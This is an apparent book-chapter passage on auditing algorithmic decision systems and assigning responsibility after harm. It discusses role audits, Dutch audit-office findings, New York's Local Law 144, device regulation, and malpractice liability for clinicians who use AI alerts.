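| Internal auditor | Most of the organisation's own records, staff and systems | Answers from managers and a plan to fix problems | Nothing, though the audit committee can press management |
| Hired external auditor | What the contract and the client provide | More evidence, as a condition of signing | Nothing, but can withhold a certificate or a favourable opinion |
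| State audit office | Files across many public bodies | Documents and explanations, under its statute | Usually nothing; it reports to parliament or a council |
| Ombudsman | The file behind a complaint, and patterns across complaints | Documents and often testimony | Usually nothing; it recommends a remedy |
| Sector regulator | What organisations must file, and what its inspectors find | Information and access | Corrections, restrictions or fines, within its own field |

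A warning from an audit office may not lead to action. In 2021 Rotterdam's municipal audit office warned that a risk score for welfare fraud might be using gender and area of residence. According to Compact, a member of the Dutch parliament raised this with the interior minister, who declined to commission a national investigation, partly because the municipalities were responsible for investigating. The Australian department that runs the aged-care tool likewise only noted the Ombudsman's main recommendation.

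Regulators can give orders, but only about the law they enforce. The ICO can inspect a British council and order it to change how it uses personal data, but can't order it to move the boundary between two bands of home care on the grounds that the lower band gives people too little help.

Internal auditors can usually start soonest because they already have access to the building and the records. They can examine the vendor's test results and update history only if the contract allows it.

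### Auditing the model and auditing the roles

An accuracy audit compares a system's outputs with what happened. A role audit checks whether the people who held the decision rights exercised them. The invented hospital's deterioration alert could pass the accuracy audit and fail the role audit. It might flag 400 of every 500 deteriorating patients, exactly as expected, while nurses on one ward dismiss alerts without visiting the patients and nurses on another wait for a doctor's permission that they don't need under the role map.

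A model may also get worse while everyone follows the map perfectly, and an auditor who checks only roles would report no problem. An audit of roles can't establish whether a particular override was right either. Judging that requires a panel of people who know the cases.

An analyst can check accuracy from scores and outcomes, but an auditor checking roles has to find out what people saw and what they believed they were allowed to do. New York's State Comptroller audited state agencies in 2025 and, according to Public Personnel Law (2025), found a gap between the state's eight-page AI policy and how agencies understood their responsibilities, which he could not have found by reading the policy alone.

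### A procedure for auditing roles

Suppose the auditor of the invented city wants to check its home-care assessments, where only a senior assessor can approve an override.

The auditor draws 240 of last year's decisions at random from three groups: 120 in which the software's result stood, 60 overrides, and 60 in which the care assessor proposed an override and the senior assessor refused. The head of assessment shouldn't choose the cases or know in advance which ones will be drawn. If one in twenty decisions in a group broke the role map, a random sample of 60 would miss every breach only about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). Because overrides and refusals are rarer than accepted results, the auditor has to report each group separately or weight the groups before giving a figure for the whole city.

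**Trace each decision.** The auditor then answers the same questions about every case.

| Question | Evidence | What calls for a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the output? | System log, staff rota | A shared login, or a person the map doesn't name |
| What else did they see? | Visit notes, phone records, log of opened files | Nobody opened anything except the result |
| How long did they take? | Time between opening the result and signing | A few seconds for a complicated case |
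| Did they depart from the output? | The software's band and the final award | The same sentence given as the reason in case after case |
| Who had the last word? | Approval record, messages about the case | An approver who isn't on the map or who gains from a lower award |

Sign-off times are easy to misread. An assessor may have thought the case through on the drive back from the resident's home and signed in ten seconds, while a colleague's screen may have stayed open for twenty minutes because she was at lunch. A short time proves nothing by itself, but it is a reason to ask the assessor about the case.

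Auditors can compare the cases with the role map. Each mismatch means either that someone exceeded their authority or that the map is wrong. If a team manager approved nine overrides while the senior assessor was on leave, the city probably needs to name a deputy.

The auditor should interview assessors without their managers present and ask about real events, such as when they last thought the result was wrong and what they did. Interviews can uncover decisions that left no record, such as an assessor changing a resident's answers until the software produced the band she wanted. The auditor should include people who have never proposed an override, since they may not know that they can.

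The audit team should test the complaint route by telephoning and writing as invented residents who think their hours are wrong. They should record whether they reach someone who can get the band changed, what reasons they are given and how long it takes. One senior person has to know about the test so that nobody schedules care for an invented resident. The team should also follow some real complaints from start to finish.

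Suppose the senior assessor told the auditor that 15 of the 60 refusals were made because of the budget. Under the map, the city must consult the director of finance about the boundaries between bands, but the director has no part in individual cases. An accuracy audit wouldn't have revealed that some cases were decided on budget grounds.

At 45 minutes a case, one auditor would need 180 hours, or nearly five weeks, to trace 240 decisions, not counting interviews. A small council could examine fewer cases each year and rotate among its systems, but it could then miss rare breaches.

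### What the Dutch state auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, has examined government algorithms since 2021. It first developed a framework for checking governance, data and models, privacy, and IT controls. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) also says citizens must know where to ask questions and lodge objections.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied the framework to nine systems in current use, some simple and some complex. Three met all the basic requirements, including one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, and the other six did not. Two of the organisations had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of these, the office for identity data, couldn't independently verify that its algorithm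 judged passport photographs correctly. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

The auditors chose the nine algorithms partly because they were risky and affected many people, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms fall short. The review also checked for safeguards more than for wrong decisions. The state secretary for digitisation took immediate action in response. But the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed at odds with her intentions.

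The Court came closer to auditing roles in 2026, when it examined iTrechter, a police system that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns of suspicious behaviour. Officers on a highway team decide from experience which hits to follow, and a single hit is not enough for them to use police powers. A public prosecutor must approve each search profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year.

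That is a clear division of roles, but nobody can tell how well it works. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* tested the system against 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or in part. It also found that the police don't track what hits lead to, so nobody can say how many hits officers follow or how many of those produce anything. Without such a record, an auditor can't tell whether officers' discretion filters out bad hits or adds bias. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), its answers to parliament, added that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination.

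Dutch Customs had a similar gap. It uses thousands of fixed-rule profiles to select shipments for inspection, hundreds of them aimed at military goods and goods with both civilian and military uses. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) examined a few of these. Some had one hit or none in 2024. Another was set up wrongly, so all but one of its hits came from the wrong profile, and the remaining hit led to no findings. When a profile produced a hit, it was unclear whether an inspection followed or what inspectors found. Customs' procedure required staff to evaluate profiles by what inspections found, but the evaluations the auditors saw mainly counted hits and inspections.

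The auditors examined too few profiles to judge the rest, and a profile with no hits may be meant to detect something rare and serious. They found that Customs cannot show that the profiles work, but they don't claim that the profiles fail.

### When organisations report on themselves

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

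The main test is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The ratio doesn't measure how well the tool picks good employees or whether a recruiter read the applications it rejected. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

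The roles still matter because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters use the score as one consideration among several, which nobody outside the company can easily check.

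*Null Compliance*, by Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. These low counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with nothing on its website might be breaking the law, might not use an automated hiring tool, or might have concluded that its tool wasn't covered. The study's title refers to this uncertainty. By November 2024 the public total had risen to at least 116 audits, but that still doesn't show how many there should have been.

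The New York State Comptroller's auditors checked the city agency that enforces Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 potential cases. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline. N'dure, in a vendor's guide to the law, lists 75% of these calls among the audit's unflattering findings.

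The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and the agency promised improvements. The difference between one and 17 is good evidence that the agency's reviews missed problems. But the 17 potential breaches were still unproven, and the difference doesn't measure how many employers in the city break the law.

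Public bodies pose the same problem. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems. It found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems and had entered only 5% in the public register of algorithms. Because the EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on high-risk systems, organisations have a reason to rate their own systems as lower risk. Slides by van Noordt (2024) quote one organisation that had labelled its simpler systems "minimal" risk and expected to reclassify some of its systems once it did the actual classification. The court's survey covers only what organisations knew about and chose to report. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). The city says its latest annual list is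 the longest yet, which could reflect more tools or better reporting.

In October 2025, staff at Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions, to test what an ordinary person could find out. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. No agency had published a policy on when and how to use it. One of the ten said on its website that it didn't use AI in decisions without human oversight, but staff found outside evidence that it calculated fees automatically.

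An agency may be authorised to automate decisions and not do it, so the 17% figure doesn't show that the other 83% were hiding something. The OAIC found outside evidence of undisclosed use at only two agencies, and it didn't ask any agency directly. For 17 of the 23 agencies, public sources didn't show whether they automated decisions.

Even full disclosure reveals little about people's roles in automated decisions. The health department was one of the four agencies that disclosed automation, and weeks later it told aged-care assessors not to change the software's ongoing home-support levels. From 10 December 2026, according to Mondaq, organisations under the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies when a program makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that significantly affect people. This will help people discover that a system exists, but they will still need someone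 with access to the files to find out whether an official could have changed its result.

### Where device regulators stop and hospitals begin

For clinical software, a device regulator does part of the checking before the hospital buys anything. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

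- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the exemption narrowly and listed sepsis alert software as an example of a device. The agency issued a more lenient version in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A deterioration alert still fits the exemption poorly, because a nurse who must respond within minutes has little time to review the basis for a learned model's alert.

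The FDA judges the fourth condition mainly from the product's intended use and the information the software supplies, without observing how clinicians use it on a night shift. A product can therefore escape device regulation because a clinician is able to check its output, even in a hospital where no clinician has time to do so. The hospital has to test whether its own clinicians can do this checking, with the simulated shift before launch and the audit of roles afterwards.

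When the FDA authorises a product, it examines the manufacturer's claims and the evidence for them. It doesn't regulate how doctors practise, so it won't choose a hospital's cut-off or decide whether a nurse such as Melissa Beebe needs a physician's approval to override an alert. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to a product. The manufacturer can then update its model within that plan without a new review, while the hospital may still be using a cut-off it chose for the old version.

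When a medical device may have caused a death, American hospitals must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. If the nurse's login or the version number is missing from the record, neither the hospital nor the regulator can tell whether the product or the staffing was at fault.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses a different test. Its guidance usually treats decision-support software as a medical device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data, even a simple calculation. Software that only supplies reference material may not count as a device. What the software does matters more than whether a clinician can review it, so a fixed-rule dose calculator can be a device.

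British rules cover more software in this respect, but much of it belongs to the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance. The government has said it will move more software into higher classes, which require outside assessment. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care.

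The second of the two NHS risk standards gives a hospital its own duties, which begin where the manufacturer's safety case ends. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care providers in England, can inspect the hospital and restrict its services if care is unsafe, but it doesn't approve software. An inspector who wants to know whether an alert is safe on a particular ward should therefore ask for the hospital's own test results as well as the manufacturer's certificate.

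### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

Employers or their vendors choose and pay the auditors under Local Law 144. The city's rules bar auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Ratios below that level are commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The high ratios could mean that auditors were lenient, that the tools were fair, or that employers didn't publish poor results.

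The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. They later also tied pay to accuracy. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

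The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than a caseworker's authority. But a second auditor can retrace 20 of the 240 home-care decisions and compare findings. A regulator or council committee can also assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy. Cities that copy Local Law 144 should at least assign the auditors and repeat some of their checks.

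Public auditors aren't fully independent either. Dutch law requires an external audit every four years of how Customs handles police data. The central government's audit service, which belongs to the same ministry as Customs, carried out the latest one. It still found that Customs had not fully met the legal requirements (*Auditrapport ADR Douane WPG*, 2026). So in-house auditors can be critical, but one report doesn't show how often they hold back criticism.

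### Audits that reward paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations respond to audits by making themselves easy to audit, which may not improve their work. For example, a hospital could write a role map to satisfy the auditor and then not use it.

The two Dutch cases from 2026 show how much an organisation's documents can differ from its practice. The police had never completed the legally required data protection assessment for iTrechter, yet a prosecutor reviewed each profile and officers often discussed and corrected the ones they used. Customs had a sound written procedure for evaluating its profiles but didn't follow it. An auditor who only collected documents could have failed the police and passed Customs. The missing assessment still matters, because about half the police profiles examined didn't explicitly explain why the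 personal data were necessary, and a proper assessment might have exposed that.

Starting an audit from actual decisions helps, because faking 240 past cases is harder than writing a policy, but staff can still write records just to satisfy auditors. If auditors count how many overrides have a written reason, for example, staff will learn to paste one in. Auditors should read the reasons and ask the people who wrote them to explain a few. They should also recommend dropping any form that nobody uses, because filling it in takes assessors' time away from residents.

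Auditors also need to follow up on their findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit reports on ministries every year, and told parliament that its 2026 audit would assess whether the justice ministry's latest IT measures had worked. The invented city's auditor could draw a new sample of refused overrides a year later and check whether senior assessors still cite the budget.

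## Deciding who answers after harm

Before anyone gets hurt, an audit can show that the wrong person is making a decision. After a patient or claimant is harmed, the hospital or agency has to work out which decisions contributed, and it is easiest to look no further than the last person who handled the case.

### The person nearest the accident

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. But while the crumple zone protects the driver, the operator protects the system. This can happen without anyone planning it, because of how engineers designed the system and how journalists report the accident.

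Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and let more water drain away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

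The operators did make the accident worse, so the dispute is about their share of the blame. The presidential commission on the accident also emphasised human failures, but it traced the accident to wider problems at the plant and called for better control rooms. Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they show that a moral crumple zone can form but not how often this happens.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, apply the idea to medicine. A heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine, and they fear that clinicians will draw off liability in the same way. NHS guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision and says that she may be legally accountable for it. Yet she may not know, for example, that a system recommending diabetes treatment is less accurate for patients from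 some ethnic backgrounds. (The first author, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares in the paper's conflict-of-interest statement that he is himself "a potential liability sink".)

### One missed diagnosis and three legal claims

Suppose a patient in the invented NHS hospital develops sepsis on a Saturday night. The hospital's laboratory recently stopped opening at weekends, so his blood sample goes elsewhere and the result takes four hours. Without it, the deterioration alert estimates his risk at 7%, below the 10% cut-off, and doesn't go off. The doctor on call examines him, sees the 7% in his record and diagnoses a viral infection. The doctor doesn't order antibiotics, and by morning the patient's kidneys have failed.

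His first option is to claim that the doctor was negligent. He has to prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a competent doctor, and that this caused his injury. If he had obvious signs of sepsis, the low score is a poor excuse, because a competent doctor would have acted on them. If his symptoms were ambiguous, relying partly on the score may have been reasonable. The standard may also rise as tools improve. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using an accurate tool that would have prevented an error.

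If the doctor was negligent, the hospital has to pay as her employer, under a rule called vicarious liability. So the term "liability sink" describes who is found at fault better than it describes who pays. The hospital's payment helps the doctor less than it might seem to, because the claim succeeds only if the court finds her at fault. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression, anxiety and worse even when the cause lay elsewhere in the organisation.

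The patient can also claim that the hospital was negligent, for instance because it closed the laboratory at weekends without considering the effect on the alert. This may be closer to the real cause, but it is harder to prove, because it requires evidence about decisions that managers made months earlier and a longer argument about how those decisions led to the injury. A claim against the doctor needs evidence about just one night on one ward, so the patient's lawyer has a good reason to concentrate on the doctor.

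Third, he could bring a product liability claim against the vendor, for which he has to prove that the product was defective but not that the vendor was careless. Lawton and colleagues explain why this seldom appeals to claimants in England. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, software supplied without hardware doesn't appear to count as a product. The law assesses the defect as of the date of supply, so later updates are irrelevant, and producers can rely on a state-of-the-art defence. He could sue the vendor for negligence instead, but he would have to explain what went wrong inside a model that few outsiders can examine.

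Whoever compensates an injured patient can ask the software vendor for a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. They must prove that the vendor was also liable, and the vendor may have excluded such claims in its contract. A hospital should check for that clause before it buys the software.

The argument that these rules steer claims towards clinicians convincingly explains the incentives. But Lawton and colleagues don't count actual claims, so it doesn't yet show how often clinicians take the blame for software. Strong and colleagues found that the 140 studies in their review often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

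Lawton and colleagues would prefer to change the software so that it predicts the effects of each treatment instead of recommending one. They argue that the clinician would then have a real decision to make and could more fairly answer for it. This would help in their diabetes example, but it might not help in the sepsis case, where the doctor received a prediction and no recommendation, and the prediction misled her because she didn't know what was missing from it.

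### What changes in the European Union

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The British Act of 1987 is based on the original 1985 directive. According to Lawton and colleagues, the EU recognised in its reform proposals that product liability needed adjusting for AI, where the main difficulties are stand-alone software and proof of causation.

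If software counts as a product, a patient like the one in the sepsis case has another possible defendant, but he must still prove a defect. The hospital expected its alert, at a cut-off of 10%, to miss 100 of every 500 deteriorating patients, so missing him doesn't by itself make the alert defective. A stronger argument is that a safe product would warn staff when a blood result is missing.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have addressed the difficulty of getting evidence in other compensation claims. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Claims that a doctor or hospital was careless therefore still depend on each country's own rules. Together, the revision and the withdrawal might make vendors somewhat easier to sue while leaving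 claims against clinicians much as they were. How far lawyers will change whom they sue will remain uncertain until courts have applied the new national laws. The revision doesn't change British law, and Lawton and colleagues suggest that the UK may need similar reforms.

### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Patients often sue radiologists over missed findings. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes a 30-year analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Those claims were not specifically about AI, and researchers have used hypothetical cases to study what difference AI makes.

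Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Each participant read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and one who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the system's error rate.

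In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when there was no AI. That fell only to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, but rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Among participants who learned the false omission rate, which is the share of scans the AI cleared that did contain a bleed, only a third sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed it. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it doesn't.

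This gives hospitals a practical reason to record error rates for their own patients. At the hypothetical hospital's cut-off, 1,300 of every 1,700 alerts are false. A nurse who wrongly dismissed a true alert should be able to show that figure to anyone who judges her.

A later study by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested how a radiologist's way of working affected the judgments of 282 people. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when he had reviewed it twice, although he reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. Reading a scan twice may be good practice, but a hospital that requires it to persuade juries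 could spend more time on every scan without catching more disease.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 study of how a sample of American adults judged doctors who received treatment advice from an AI system. In each scenario, the system recommended that an ovarian cancer patient receive either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. The 1,356 people included in the analysis rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

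Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults. The average ratings were:

| Dose the doctor gave | 2020: agreed with the AI | 2020: disagreed | 2023: agreed with the AI | 2023: disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
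| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. In 2023, both effects were in the same direction but smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29. The second experiment used slightly different wording for the question, so the drop doesn't prove that Americans now think less of AI. In both years, doctors who received standard advice were rated higher if they followed it, while those who received unusual advice got fairly similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected it.

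Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts have no lay jurors and give great weight to the medical experts they appoint. The doctors were more lenient than the American public, and rated even the least favoured decision, rejecting standard advice, at 5.31. However, they came from four academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than court-appointed experts.

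All of these experiments differ from real trials in ways that could change the result. Participants read a short text alone, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. In both chemotherapy studies, the researchers stipulated that the treatment had caused the harm, which is often disputed in real cases. Many claims settle before trial, and in England a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury.

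Participants in the experiments also judged only whether the doctor was at fault, so we can't tell from the results whether she takes blame that belongs to the hospital or the vendor. The results do suggest that she has a legal incentive to agree with the system. That is worrying because even experienced radiologists often follow wrong suggestions.

### Whom clinicians hold responsible

Clinicians mostly accept that they should answer for their patients, but many want others to answer too. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 clinicians, administrators and developers in one NHS trust. Of these, 28 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it. At least 11 people must have held both views. (The paper's table words the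 second view as sharing between "AI & clinicians", which would leave out everyone who could actually share the blame.)

Willingness to take responsibility seems to depend on having a choice. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) reports a pilot survey of 42 people, mostly patients and clinicians. Of these, 36 considered it important or essential for professionals to know that they are responsible for how they use AI and for its effects. But one respondent objected that this works only if clinicians can decline to use the system or have a better alternative. The same respondent complained about people "who have never seen a patient" introducing technology and making clinicians responsible for the results. Another thought responsibility should lie with the hospital or trust, since clinicians don't necessarily choose what it buys.

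Clinicians also worry about being sued whatever they do. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians feared legal action for failing to respond to a risk score or responding too slowly, and wanted to know where their personal liability ended. A British GP quoted in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* expected patients to sue doctors for not ordering every test a chatbot suggested. Of the 20 professionals interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three worried about the legal consequences of not following a recommendation, but two thought AI could help them by documenting the reasons for a decision.

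Few clinicians know the law well enough to judge their own liability. Popa and colleagues tested 109 professionals in one Romanian network on who is responsible after an AI error, what evidence matters and what they must report. The average score was 11.6 out of 20, and only about a quarter were familiar with the EU's AI Act. People who scored higher felt more confident about disclosing an error (correlation 0.49), though a one-time survey can't show that knowledge caused the confidence.

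These studies give hospitals a reason to decide in advance who will answer for harm, since a clinician who expects to take the blame alone may not report an error. Most of the studies are small, however, and none can establish who ought to answer.

### When a rule harms many people at once

A benefits rule can harm thousands of people without any official making a mistake in an individual case, whereas a doctor judges each patient separately. Australia's Robodebt debt-collection programme relied on a fixed rule, income averaging. An invented example shows the flaw in such a rule. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She earns nothing while she claims, so she receives the full amount.

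If the agency spreads a benefit recipient's annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. Her benefit should then have been A$400 lower, and the software calculates a debt of A$5,200 although she reported everything correctly. A caseworker who checks the arithmetic will find no error. The mistake was treating a yearly average as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight, so the people who must answer for it are those who approved the rule, learned that it produced false debts, or had the power to stop it.

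A risk model adds to the people who may have to answer for harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, such a model helped the tax authority wrongly accuse thousands of parents, but someone still had to turn a score into an accusation. An inquiry into that kind of harm therefore has to establish who did so, who chose the model, and who knew that it discriminated. Bovens's problem of many hands is especially severe here, because each person can truthfully point to someone else's contribution.

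An official can also have formal responsibility without any real power, like the delegates in Australia's aged-care system, whom the health department expects to approve the level of support the software assigns. A wrong decision would carry a delegate's name, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the department rather than individual delegates. An outside investigator can therefore avoid blaming the person in the moral crumple zone, at least when examining a whole system instead of a single complaint. But the Ombudsman could only recommend changes, and the older people went without the right help in the meantime.

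In government, it is also easier for harm to lead to compensation without sanctions, or sanctions without compensation. When an agency repays a false debt, the taxpayer bears the cost, and the officials who approved the rule may lose nothing. The claimant is no better off if a minister only dismisses those officials. An inquiry should report on both compensation and sanctions, because either one alone can make it look as though someone has answered for the harm.

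### Four ways to allocate blame

Blame could follow control, benefit, the ability to insure or professional duty, and in the sepsis case these point to different people.

If responsibility follows control, everyone who could have prevented the harm answers for it: the doctor, whoever closed the laboratory, the medical director who accepted the alert's risks, and the vendor that didn't build a warning. Control is the fairest basis for blaming an individual, but it is slow and expensive to apply, and an injured patient shouldn't have to wait while four parties argue about their shares.

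If blame follows benefit, the vendor answers for the harm because it earns money from the alert, and the hospital answers because the alert saves staff time. This is appealing because whoever takes the profit should bear the losses. But blame would then also fall on other patients, who benefit from the alert too, and on the hospital even if it ran the system without fault.

The hospital and the vendor can insure against harm much more easily than one doctor can pay for it. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and software developers to pool the risk through insurance. A pool could pay patients quickly, without anyone first deciding who was at fault. But if every member paid the same premium, a careless vendor would cost the others money and have little reason to improve. Premiums should therefore depend partly on each member's safety record.

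Professional duty makes doctors answerable for the care they give, regardless of the software's output or the contract's terms. Patients need this protection because clinicians could otherwise excuse almost any decision by blaming the software. But if professional duty is the only basis for assigning responsibility, the clinician becomes a "liability sink", held liable even for harm caused by the software's errors.

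These bases for blame can coexist because they suit different consequences. The hospital should compensate the patient, because it can insure and because it chose to use the system, and it should then recover from the vendor the share that reflects the vendor's control. Everyone who held a relevant decision right should have to explain how they used it. A professional tribunal should consider only whether the doctor did what a competent colleague would have done with the same information and time. The main objection is that hospitals would sometimes pay for vendors' mistakes that they can't prove. But that gives hospitals a reason to demand better contract terms, which individual doctors can't negotiate.

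### Tracing the harm back through each decision

The hospital's role map can serve as the agenda for an incident review. Neither the critical-care lead nor the medical director should chair the review, because their own decisions are in question. A clinician from another hospital could chair it instead and report to the board's quality committee.

On the first day, the hospital saves the alert's record, the times the inputs arrived and the staff rota. Staff in the trust that Nouis and colleagues studied worried that logs from AI systems didn't feed into its investigations of serious incidents. Without those logs, reviewers won't know what the doctor saw when she acted.

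The patient should learn early that software played a part, and he or his family should be able to ask the reviewers questions. They may know something the records omit, for example that his wife had told a nurse he was confused.

The reviewers work backwards from the injury. For each decision right, they ask who held it, what the holder knew at the time, whether the holder had the power and time to decide differently, and whether a different decision would have changed the outcome. In the sepsis case, they might find the following.

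| Decision right | Finding | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the output | The doctor took 7% to mean a low risk; nothing on the screen showed that a result was missing | Ask the vendor for a warning, and tell staff about the fault now |
| Override | She could have ordered antibiotics without approval | Judge her on the patient's symptoms and her workload |
| Cut-off | With the blood result, the score would have been 16% | Leave the cut-off where it is |
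| Suspension | Scores stop when the laboratory feed fails for an hour, but a closed laboratory didn't count as a failure | The critical-care lead rewrites the trigger |
| Risk acceptance | The medical director accepted the risk of late results when the laboratory still opened at weekends | The director explains why nobody reopened the decision |
| Purchase | The vendor knew that missing results lowered the score and mentioned it only in the instructions | Seek a contribution from the vendor |

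The table omits the most important decision, which was to close the laboratory at weekends. Whoever made it was saving money on tests and probably never thought about the alert, so it wasn't on the role map. Reviewers should ask what else changed in the months before the harm, and the hospital should add any such decision to the map.

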